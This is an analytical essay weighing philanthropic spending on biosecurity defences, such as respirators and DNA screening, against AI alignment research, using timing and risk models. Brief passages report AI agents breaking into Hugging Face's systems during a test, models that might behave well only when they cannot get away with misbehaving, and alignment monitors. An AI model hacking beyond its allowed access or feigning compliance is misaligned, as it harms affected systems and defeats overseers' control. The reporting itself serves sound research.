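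The lungs are the hardest route to protect because they have a large surface, nobody can stop breathing for long, and water, food and skin are easier to clean than air. Wealthy countries have largely eliminated epidemics from dirty water but still have respiratory pandemics. The plan therefore relies mainly on elastomeric respirators, reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters. A typical one keeps out 99% of particles, costs less than $50, works for six months without new filters and lasts more than ten years in storage. A disposable N95 mask costs a dollar or less but protects perhaps a tenth as well, and powered respirators protect far better but cost at least $600. If two people who meet both wear respirators that also filter the air they breathe out, each mask cuts exposure a hundredfold, and together they cut it ten-thousandfold.

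Respirators give some reason to be less pessimistic than Sotos about biological defence. People can make them years before an attack and hand them out before anyone has identified the microbe.

Most people would not need a respirator straight away. Studies suggest that protecting 12 to 45 million people in the United States would probably be enough to keep power, water, hospitals and other essential services running. These workers would wear respirators while everyone else stayed at home and scientists developed drugs and vaccines, the fourth pillar. Snyder-Beattie thinks the first three pillars could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

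| Defence | Target for the end of 2027 | Estimated cost | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | 30 million respirators for critical workers in the United States | Under $500 million | ProEquip, a nonprofit, is working on a stockpile |
| Clean buildings | Instructions that let ordinary people protect a building within two weeks, cutting exposure at least a thousandfold | $5–10 million a year | Rough tests with tape and towels achieved about thirtyfold |
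| Detection | Recognising any new pathogen a month before most people would catch it | Under $100 million a year | Early pilots that sequence all the genetic material in a sample |

The budget of $500 million for 30 million respirators assumes a price of about $17 each, a third of the $50 that *The Four Pillars* uses elsewhere. Some overseas manufacturers say they can already make them for less than $5, so $17 is plausible. If infections double every three days, as the detection target assumes, they would grow about a thousandfold in 30 days, so a system that detected the pathogen when 0.1% of people had caught it would give roughly a month's warning.

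According to 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie's team thinks the full plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. Suppose, generously, that a billion dollars would achieve this. The next table shows the share of AI risk that a billion dollars would have to remove to do as much good. The tournament rows use the tournament's estimates of extinction risk.

| Whose estimates | Risk from biology | Risk from AI | Percentage points removed by halving the biological risk | Equivalent share of the AI risk |
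|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (midpoints) | 2% | 25% | 1 | 4% |
| Ord | 3.3% | 10% | 1.7 | 17% |
| Tournament experts | 1% | 3% | 0.5 | 17% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.38% | 0.005 | 1.3% |

These figures leave out the people respirators would save in a lesser pandemic, which strengthens the case for biosecurity. But the figures also rely on the plan's own designers to judge how well it would work.

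### Limits of the defences

Nobody has tested the plan at anything like full scale, and it depends on people wearing the equipment properly. Snyder-Beattie expects they would if infection meant certain death. But if a disease killed only one in fifty of those it infected, many people might refuse, as many refused masks during the Covid-19 pandemic.

People also cannot eat or sleep in a respirator. If a disease spreads only from person to person, they can do both safely by keeping apart. But mirror bacteria could persist in soil, water and dust, so people might have to filter the air in their homes for months, and farming outdoors could become impossible for a year or more. Even a good respirator might not be enough protection for those who had to go outside. The defences are therefore least certain against mirror bacteria, the scenario that most often persuades people that biology could cause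 extinction, and look much stronger against a severe but recoverable pandemic.

AI might help someone design a pathogen in weeks, but equipping a country's critical workers takes months and installing air filtration takes years. So money spent after an outbreak begins would buy far less protection.

Stopping an attack in advance would be better still, but a single failure of prevention may be all an attacker needs. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious customers. Unlike a respirator, this check depends partly on knowing what to look for, and software that designs new sequences could weaken it. In early 2026, screening was largely voluntary in the United States. A 2025 executive order had called for new screening rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without them. A bill was before the Senate. The largest suppliers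 already screen their orders. A law would extend screening to smaller ones, and campaigning for it costs very little compared with a national stockpile.

Even the plan's backers think some parts of it deserve more support than others. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) lists protective equipment, clean air, and safeguards on AI models and DNA synthesis among its core priorities. Early-warning sequencing and ultraviolet disinfection fall outside those priorities, and Coefficient Giving says it is much less likely to fund proposals for them.

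Cyber defence has no equivalent of the respirator, because software has countless weak points and gains new ones with every update, while the human body has a few entrances that never change. But a repair costs almost nothing to copy, and defenders can use AI to search their own systems before attackers do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI will offer AI tools, training and technical help to American operators of essential services. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba points out that large companies can pay for their own protection, and so expects the OpenAI Foundation to concentrate on important organisations with fewer resources. For a charitable funder, too, an extra dollar probably achieves more at a small water utility than at a bank.

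### Alignment research in 2026

It is much harder to judge whether a billion dollars could remove 4% of the risk from AI. A 10% chance of cutting the risk by 40% would be enough. The Delphi study's figures for precautions are little help, since they do not refer to particular measures or costs.

Some years ago, extra money produced little alignment research because few people knew what to try. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says this had changed by early 2025. Better AI models had made safety experiments more productive, and the field now lacked funding and trained people rather than useful lines of research. Coefficient Giving raised its spending on technical safety research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

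AI systems have since begun to do some of this research. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If this also works on large models, funders could support alignment research by buying computing power, and the shortage of people would matter less.

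But the agents could measure whether a method made a model less sycophantic. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a superintelligence would keep accepting correction once it could refuse. Someone has to judge which research would help with such a problem, and AI is still poor at that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose between the safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from luck. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and another, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. The supply of experienced researchers therefore still limits what money can achieve on the least well-defined problems.

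Training methods have improved too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though the training was about advising others. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test, but not its results in separate audits.

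The main result is encouraging because the training affected the models' behaviour in a situation quite unlike the one they had practised. Direct training failed, which is a reason to distrust any single alignment score, since a developer could achieve an excellent score without making the model safer in other situations.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, was more cautious in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team had hoped to explain neural networks fully but found this difficult, and now favours safety work that can produce results within 18 months. There has been more progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic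 already runs monitors based on these tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

That change of direction has mixed implications for funders. Practical monitoring tools offer benefits that can be checked within two years. But a full explanation of how a model works now looks further away, and it might have given much stronger grounds for trusting a system more capable than its makers.

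All these results come from models that people can still switch off and retrain. The methods are most likely to carry over to superintelligence if AI improves in small steps, because researchers could then use trustworthy systems from each generation to check the next. They are least likely to carry over if models behave well only because they can't get away with misbehaving. Such a model could get the same test scores as a sincerely well-behaved one, just as the thief and the honest borrower in Yudkowsky's example both return the ten dollars.

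Failures outside planned experiments also provide evidence. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Coefficient Giving describes the hack as coordinated by several agents over several days. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that Coefficient Giving funds, helped conduct an independent investigation. The incident is evidence that current methods do not reliably prevent serious misbehaviour. It also gave researchers a real case to study while the consequences were still limited. Those who disagree with Yudkowsky expect the field to progress by studying such cases.

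On this evidence, a billion dollars might well remove 4% of the risk from AI, but 1% or 15% would be hard to rule out. Estimates for biosecurity are also uncertain, but a funder can at least count respirators and test them on people.

### How money and people are divided now

Private funders give much more to AI safety than to biosecurity. Figures in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers, add up to about $550 million for AI safety in 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Most of the growth comes from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation. The totals are rough, since some funders give to others on the list. They also include some work against misuse.

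Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, more than twice what it had granted for biosecurity so far that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, favours AI more heavily. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), it gave about $29 million of its $34.3 million to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity. That ratio of nearly twelve to one is close to the ratio between Cotra's two estimates of risk.

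The OpenAI Foundation is harder to classify. Besides biosecurity and model safety, its AI resilience programme covers cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba says it was finalising more than $130 million in grants but does not break the total down by area. The early OpenAI team believed a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. Zaremba still considers alignment critical but now calls it "only one part of the puzzle".

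Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, reports that the British government plans to spend £165 million on biosecurity and £120 million on the AI Security Institute, which studies both misuse and loss of control. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic will together give the new laboratory up to £200 million in computing credits, access to models and technical support rather than cash. The laboratory will first work on detecting new threats early and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. Neither task involves stockpiling respirators, so the laboratory does little for the most neglected part of Snyder-Beattie's plan.

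American biodefence budgets are larger than all of these. The Pentagon requested $1.61 billion for chemical and biological defence in the 2026 fiscal year. The Trump administration wanted to cut the budget of the agency that develops emergency vaccines and drugs by more than a third, but Congress increased it slightly. If all this money counts as work on the same problem, biosecurity is not neglected.

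Much biodefence spending prepares for threats that officials already know. After the anthrax letters of 2001, annual US spending on biodefence rose from about $700 million to about $4 billion within a year, and a large share went to anthrax. A single anthrax vaccine later took up nearly half of the national emergency stockpile's budget for a decade. Global health money also has other aims. The Pandemic Fund (2026) awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in February for general preparedness. Only about 160 people worldwide work full time on biological risks that could threaten humanity's survival, and perhaps fewer than 30 of them work on physical defences.

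AI companies fund a good deal of alignment research themselves, because customers won't pay for an agent that lies or deletes their files. They have less commercial reason to study failures that would appear only in much stronger systems. Defences against misuse such as mask stockpiles lack this commercial support, because hardly anyone can make a profit by preparing for a pandemic that may never come.

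The companies' safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that require extra precautions, pay close attention to misuse. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself, the last of which bears most directly on loss of control. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. Companies can measure whether a model helps with virology more easily than whether it has the wrong aims, which may partly explain why the frameworks treat misuse and misalignment differently. The frameworks do not show how many employees work on each problem.

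### The next person and the next dollar

Cotra's advice that generalists work on biosecurity is less clear-cut than it was in 2025. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that too few people can find and check projects for them to fund. The appeal may overstate the shortage because it is meant to attract recruits. If it is accurate, though, AI safety now needs the same capable organisers whom Cotra wanted to send to biosecurity.

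Biosecurity also needs founders, and has a far smaller pool to draw from. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page lists a team of 11, whereas the *Bulletin* estimates that about 70 people at the organisation work on AI safety. In either field, a competent founder could create a project that money alone would not produce. Coefficient Giving says that many of its best grants began with a search for someone to run an organisation that did not yet exist. For most generalists, the choice should therefore depend more on which project they could lead than on the ratio between the two risks.

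The field already expects to spend about $1.8 billion on AI risk in 2026. If returns are logarithmic, another billion would achieve about two-thirds as much as a doubling, so a doubling would have to remove a little over 6% of the risk from AI for the extra billion to remove 4%. Someone who shares Cotra's estimates could reasonably prefer to pay for the respirators first. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimates needs a doubling to remove only about 2%, and would probably choose AI unless they also gave considerable weight to recoverable pandemics.

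Biosecurity's advantage would also shrink as funders spent more on it. The first three pillars have a fairly short list of targets and a stated price. Once critical workers have respirators and someone has tested the instructions for clean buildings, the next hundred million dollars will probably achieve much less than the first.

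## Which risk comes first

AI systems can already help with some of the work behind a biological weapon, and nobody has yet built a general superintelligence. Sotos treats this order as a reason to deal with misuse first. But which danger arrives first does not settle which one to work on first, because the later one may need more preparation, just as a student with an easy exam on Monday and a hard one on Tuesday would be unwise to spend the whole weekend studying for Monday's.

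### Reasons to start with the earlier risk

The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives two reasons to work on nearer risks first. Only people working today can do anything about a risk that arrives next year, whereas a risk thirty years away will receive thirty years of other people's effort. People can also see what would help against a near danger, but much of their work on a distant one may turn out to be irrelevant because they can't see far ahead.

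An early disaster could also cause civilization to collapse before anyone can finish alignment research or use it. Most misuse would not do that much damage. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and AI research carried on. The experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, which is about 0.8% over twenty years if the risk is spread evenly. Even if every such plague ended alignment research for good, the research would lose less than 1% of its expected value.

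Sotos's figures give very different risks depending on how many people are capable of causing a collapse. At his rate, each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so per year, so 3,000 people create about a 6% chance of collapse within twenty years. With 180,000 people the chance is 97%, and hardly any long-term work on superintelligence would be worth starting. The same argument would favour alignment if superintelligence came first, because a takeover would end biosecurity work too.

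### Cotton-Barratt's two models

The other two reasons are easier to put into a formula. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared two versions of the same danger, one in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years (S, for soon) and one in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years (L, for later). Most people thought the later date much more likely, and he asked whether safety work should therefore concentrate on it.

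The value of one extra unit of work on either problem, v, is the chance p that people will face the problem, multiplied by the chance m that the extra unit solves it:

v = p × m

To estimate m, he started from the fact that nobody knew how hard either problem was. Suppose a solution could take anywhere from ten to ten million researcher-years, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain the true figure. There are six such steps, so every tenfold increase in effort adds a sixth to the chance of success. The chance of success therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of total effort, and the gain from one extra unit of effort is inversely proportional to the total. An extra year of work adds ten times as much to a field that will do 100 years of work as to one that will do 1,000.

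Two more quantities complete the model. The total relevant work that people will do before they need a solution is r, and n measures how useful a unit of work done today will turn out to be. So m is proportional to n/r, and

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The last fraction is inverted because more work by other people makes each extra unit of work less valuable. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of every term from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked.

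| Term | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Chance of facing each problem | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Usefulness of work done now | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work before the deadline | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work done so far | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the formula gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. Extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI, although early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

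This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. His second model assumes the opposite, that a field grows exponentially because existing work attracts more. If someone adds 1% to all the work done so far, the total will still be 1% higher in thirty years. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls, so the date no longer matters. What matters is how much work it takes to add 1%, which depends on h, the work already done:

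v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

On this model, work on late AI was about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie in between.

The inputs were little more than educated guesses. The first model gives about 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every term and 153 with the highest. He acknowledged that the assumption about returns also matters. If the chance of success rose with the square root of effort instead of its logarithm, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2 and the result of 3.3 would fall to about 1. He concluded only that neither problem was several orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other, so an unusually good project on one could easily beat a typical project on the other.

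### Misuse and superintelligence in the same formula

In an appendix, Cotton-Barratt gives a version of the first model for any two existential risks, A and B:

v(A)/v(B) = p(A)/p(B) × c(A)/c(B) × n(A)/n(B) × r(B)/r(A)

The new term, c, accounts for differences in how uncertain we are about each problem's difficulty. If the effort needed for biological defence could lie anywhere within a thousandfold range, and the effort needed for alignment anywhere within a millionfold range, then each tenfold increase in effort would raise the chance of success by about 33 percentage points in biology but only about 17 in alignment. The ratio c(A)/c(B) would then be 2, and it is unlikely to be much larger.

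Let A be misuse and B be misaligned superintelligence. We can use the midpoints of Cotra's estimates for p, 2% for biology and 25% for AI, so the first ratio is 0.08. Suppose for now that c and n are the same for both risks, that AI safety keeps receiving 5.4 times as much money each year as biosecurity, and that people need the biological defences within two years. Then only the date of superintelligence varies.

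| Years until superintelligence | Total work on superintelligence ÷ total work on misuse | Value of an extra dollar on misuse ÷ value on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 27 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 54 | 4.3 |

If superintelligence is two years away, both problems have the same deadline, so misuse gets no extra priority for coming earlier. An extra dollar then does 2.3 times as much good on alignment as on misuse, the same as in a comparison that ignores timing. Each additional year before superintelligence adds a year of alignment work by other people, and misuse becomes the better use of the dollar when superintelligence is somewhere between four and five years away. A c ratio of 2 would double every figure in the last column and move that crossover to a little over two years.

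Misuse doesn't have a single deadline, however. Air filters installed in 2030 still protect people from an attack in 2031, so future biosecurity workers can contribute too. The lower rows therefore exaggerate how much depends on acting now. The table also keeps the misuse risk at 2% in every row, although a longer wait gives attackers more chances. It counts only existential catastrophes, so a funder who also cares about recoverable ones should use a higher figure for misuse.

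The date of superintelligence doesn't affect the answer in the second model either, if past work on the two risks is also in the ratio of 5.4 to 1 and both fields grow at the same rate. The answer is then 0.43 whether superintelligence is two years away or twenty. Timing therefore favours misuse only to the extent that today's spending on alignment fails to attract more people and money later.

### Building capacity first

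In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that much of the early effort should not go to specific risks. He imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe, then finds that another part of the problem was more important or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Because people see distant problems poorly, he thought it plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

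Other kinds of work are more valuable the earlier they happen. Finding out early that a field is heading in the wrong direction saves more effort. Early training is useful for more years. Recruitment can compound, and Ord thought that one early hour of building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. He put such activities at perhaps ten times the value of specific research done straight away. Money, influence and general skills also keep their value if a different risk turns out to be the most serious.

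He allowed for exceptions. Some research has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before. Early research can also show whether a risk is credible, and can make a subject respectable enough for other academics to join.

The argument depended on having a lot of time. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and he thought most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, resources grow 7-fold to 87-fold in twenty years, but by only 21 to 56% in two. Building capacity, an excellent plan in 2014, is therefore a poor one for anyone confident that superintelligence will arrive next year.

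### When superintelligence might arrive

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November for the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 scenario. They all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. General superintelligence would come somewhat later, though AI that outperforms top experts could bring it sooner by doing the research itself.

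Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. They take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. Several simple extrapolations point to a superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But the extrapolations depend heavily on one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters also published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

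Their dates have also moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, had a median of 2028 in April 2025, 2030 in November 2025, and December 2030 in January 2026. A funder who had moved the whole budget after each change would have wasted much effort.

Most experts who answer surveys expect a much longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and superforecasters expected it in 2047. The experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals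 at most non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost, which is a less demanding standard than superintelligence.

These forecasts date from April and May 2026, before METR's estimate, and the people who made them have tended to underestimate AI. The same survey asked for the length of the longest software task, measured by the time an expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The medians were between three and four hours, and METR announced a result of just over three hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in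 mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although full validation could take several years.

Someone who forecasts benchmark scores badly may still be right about superintelligence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect rapid gains on benchmarks but still think superintelligence is far off, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. It describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued publicly that very advanced AI is decades away. METR's estimate is harder to dismiss for that reason because it concerns the speed of real research, not a test score.

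In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord thinks that disagreement among so many well-informed people is itself a reason for a wide range of dates. His median for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned was 2038, with an 80% chance of it arriving 3 to 100 years after the essay. In a July interview with Robert Wiblin, he still gave 2038 but could not rule out the next nine months. The evidence since then is a good reason to put more weight on the next few years, but it does not justify a budget that would be useless if superintelligence arrived in 2040.

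### How much misuse risk builds up in the meantime

Misuse is a state risk, which grows with the time people spend exposed to it. Misaligned superintelligence is closer to a step risk, one that people run once, in passing through a transition. The length of the interval before superintelligence therefore has a direct effect on the first. If the chance of a catastrophe is q each year, the chance of at least one in y years is

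1 − (1 − q)^y

The table applies this to the biology experts' two estimates from 2025 of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% once AI could match top virologists.

| Years before superintelligence | Risk at 0.3% a year | Risk at 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 3% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 7% |
| 10 | 3% | 14% |
| 20 | 6% | 26% |

If the risk of misuse is 1.5% a year, someone who expects superintelligence in two years faces about a ninth as much misuse risk before it arrives as someone who expects it in twenty. Part of that period of risk may already have passed, because AI systems first reached the experts' threshold in 2025.

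Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, so a funder has to average over several possible dates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is two years away, a 25% chance that it is ten years away and a 25% chance that it is twenty. The average risk of such an epidemic before then is 11.5%, of which 10 percentage points come from the two later dates. Defences against misuse therefore mostly prepare for superintelligence arriving late, while alignment work that could be ready within two years prepares for it arriving early. By Cotton-Barratt's reasoning, that alignment work deserves more effort than the probability of an early arrival alone suggests, because in that case nobody will have time to do it later.

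The 1.5% may well be too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, which is less than 0.1% a year. A stricter definition of catastrophe could explain part of the gap. The table also uses a constant yearly risk, though better AI could raise it and better defences could lower it.

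Only a small part of this risk threatens the long-term future. Forethought estimates the chance that, within about a century, war, engineered pandemics or similar disasters other than an AI takeover will cause extinction or damage civilization badly enough to make the far future worse. Taylor puts it at 3% if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027 and 5% if this takes until 2045. MacAskill puts it at 1.5% and 4.5%. By their estimates, waiting the extra eighteen years would add two or three percentage points, and they say this risk has little effect on their overall result.

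Delaying superintelligence would leave more time for an epidemic to happen first. Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project wanted an international agreement to put off superintelligence until 2040, to give society more time to solve the problems it raises. At 1.5% a year, the risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would reach 19% over those fourteen years. Governments that agreed to a delay would have good reason to build biological defences at the same time.

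### Whether the work can finish in time

Snyder-Beattie's plan aims to have 30 million respirators in place by the end of 2027. If superintelligence arrives then, the stockpile will have protected nobody from misuse before it. If superintelligence arrives at Ord's median date of 2038, the respirators will have provided cover for ten years, about as long as they last in storage. If the chance of needing them is 1.5% a year, the chance over those ten years is 14%. Air filtration takes years to install, so it is a better investment for a funder who thinks superintelligence is probably many years away. New rules on DNA orders could take effect sooner, if legislators passed them.

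Some alignment research can also produce results quickly, such as the 18-month projects that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours. Other work takes much longer, such as a doctorate, which lasts several years. Ord recalls that he did not know what "AI governance" meant when Allan Dafoe told him about it a decade ago, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. A field founded in 2026 that developed at the same pace would mature in the mid-2030s.

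Forethought gives different advice to researchers and funders. On a 2027 timeline, skilled people would be scarcer than money, and it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before AI research became automated. It therefore advises experienced people who can start at once to concentrate on short timelines. It advises funders to focus more on timelines around 2035, when new organisations would have had time to grow and funders might be able to pay for AI systems to do much of the safety research. This advice is about preventing AI takeover, but the shortage of time affects biosecurity in much the same way, because even a large grant cannot get a factory built immediately.

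Work that prepares for AI to arrive early keeps some of its value if AI arrives later than expected, because the researchers can move on to other problems, but its supporters could lose influence. Cotton-Barratt worried in 2015 that people who seemed sure AI was coming soon would look foolish if it didn't, and would then struggle to get attention for the later risk. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many people took the AI 2027 scenario for a firm prediction. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, while specialists already working on AI safety may be betting on it too heavily.

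## How each risk changes the value of reducing the other

Reducing either risk does less to protect the long-term future when the other risk is larger. A stockpile of respirators that stops a plague in 2029 protects that future only if people also keep control of the superintelligence that arrives a few years later. Likewise, alignment research achieves nothing if a plague kills everyone before anyone can use it.

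### Surviving both

Let a be the chance that misuse causes an existential catastrophe before superintelligence arrives, and b the chance that a misaligned superintelligence causes one if humanity gets that far. The chance of avoiding both is

survival = (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Cutting the misuse risk, a, by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by 1 − b points, and cutting the superintelligence risk, b, by one point raises it by 1 − a points. At the midpoints of Cotra's estimates, a is 2% and b is 25%, so a point off the misuse risk adds 0.75 points and a point off the superintelligence risk adds 0.98. MIRI's leaders believe b is at least 90%. If it is 90%, a point off the misuse risk adds only 0.10 points, because there is a 90% chance that a takeover would destroy the future that the work had saved. A point off the superintelligence risk still adds 0.98. Sotos relies on the same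 arithmetic to argue that a superintelligence can add little risk when the risk from human attackers is already high.

The effect is small when both risks are small. In an online discussion, the philosopher Adam Elga agreed that the effect is modest for any risk people have more than a 90% chance of surviving. In his example, when the chance of surviving one risk falls to 80%, work on that risk does about 24% more good than equal work on the other.

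In the earlier calculation, which used Cotra's estimates and Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending and treated each risk separately, an extra dollar did about 2.3 times as much good on AI as on biosecurity. Accounting for how each risk changes the value of reducing the other multiplies the value of the AI dollar by 0.98 and the biosecurity dollar by 0.75, which raises the ratio to 3.0.

For a pessimist about alignment, the difference is much larger. If b is 90%, removing the whole 2% misuse risk adds only 0.2 points to the chance of survival. A research project with a one in five chance of lowering b by a single point adds about as much. So even someone who expects most alignment work to fail has a strong reason to prefer it, or diplomacy that keeps anyone from building a superintelligence. If the diplomacy worked and b fell to 10%, removing a point of misuse risk would add nine times as much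 to the chance of survival.

These points don't fully apply to a funder who mainly wants to save people alive today. Someone saved by a respirator in 2029 gains several years of life even if an AI takeover kills them in 2035.

### When people survive the other disaster

Economists have found an effect in the opposite direction. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) found that the threat of a second disaster usually raises the benefit of averting the first, measured as the largest share of its consumption that a society would permanently give up to avert it.

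The results differ because people survive the disasters in this model but come out of them poorer. Each further loss hurts a poor society more than a rich one, so a poor society has more reason to prevent the next disaster. After an existential catastrophe, there may be nobody left to benefit from having prevented other disasters. A risk of war or financial collapse can therefore strengthen the case for preventing a plague, while a risk of AI takeover weakens it.

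Martin and Pindyck were mainly interested in what happens when governments judge expensive projects one at a time. In one of their examples, two catastrophes are certain to happen at the same future date, and each will halve consumption. Welfare at each date is minus one divided by consumption, so a given loss hurts more as people become poorer. Society can avert either catastrophe by giving up 35% of its consumption now and 35% at that date. It would be willing to give up 40% at each date to avert one while the other remained, so each project seems worth its cost.

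| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society does best by averting one risk and accepting the other. Paying for the first project leaves people poorer, so paying the second 35% hurts them more than it would have on its own.

Dealing with the worst threat first and then working down the list can also fail. Martin and Pindyck derive a general rule for choosing a set of projects, in which B is the benefit of each project and K its cost, both measured as proportional changes in welfare. The best set is the one with the highest value of

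(1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) ÷ [(1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × …]

When a government averts several threats, their benefits are added together while their costs multiply. Suppose the largest threat has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and each of two smaller threats has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. Averting only the largest gives a value of 1.33, more than averting either smaller threat alone. Averting all three gives 1.37, but averting just the two smaller ones gives 1.41, so a government that began with the largest would miss the best choice.

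Martin and Pindyck also applied the rule to seven real threats, using figures they describe as speculative. They assumed that bioterrorist attacks happen about once every 25 years and that preventing them would permanently cost 3% of consumption. With moderate risk aversion, the best policy averted bioterrorism and four other threats. With stronger risk aversion, people would have given up 7.9% of consumption to prevent bioterrorism, but the best policy did not avert it because spending on larger threats had made any further loss of consumption too harmful.

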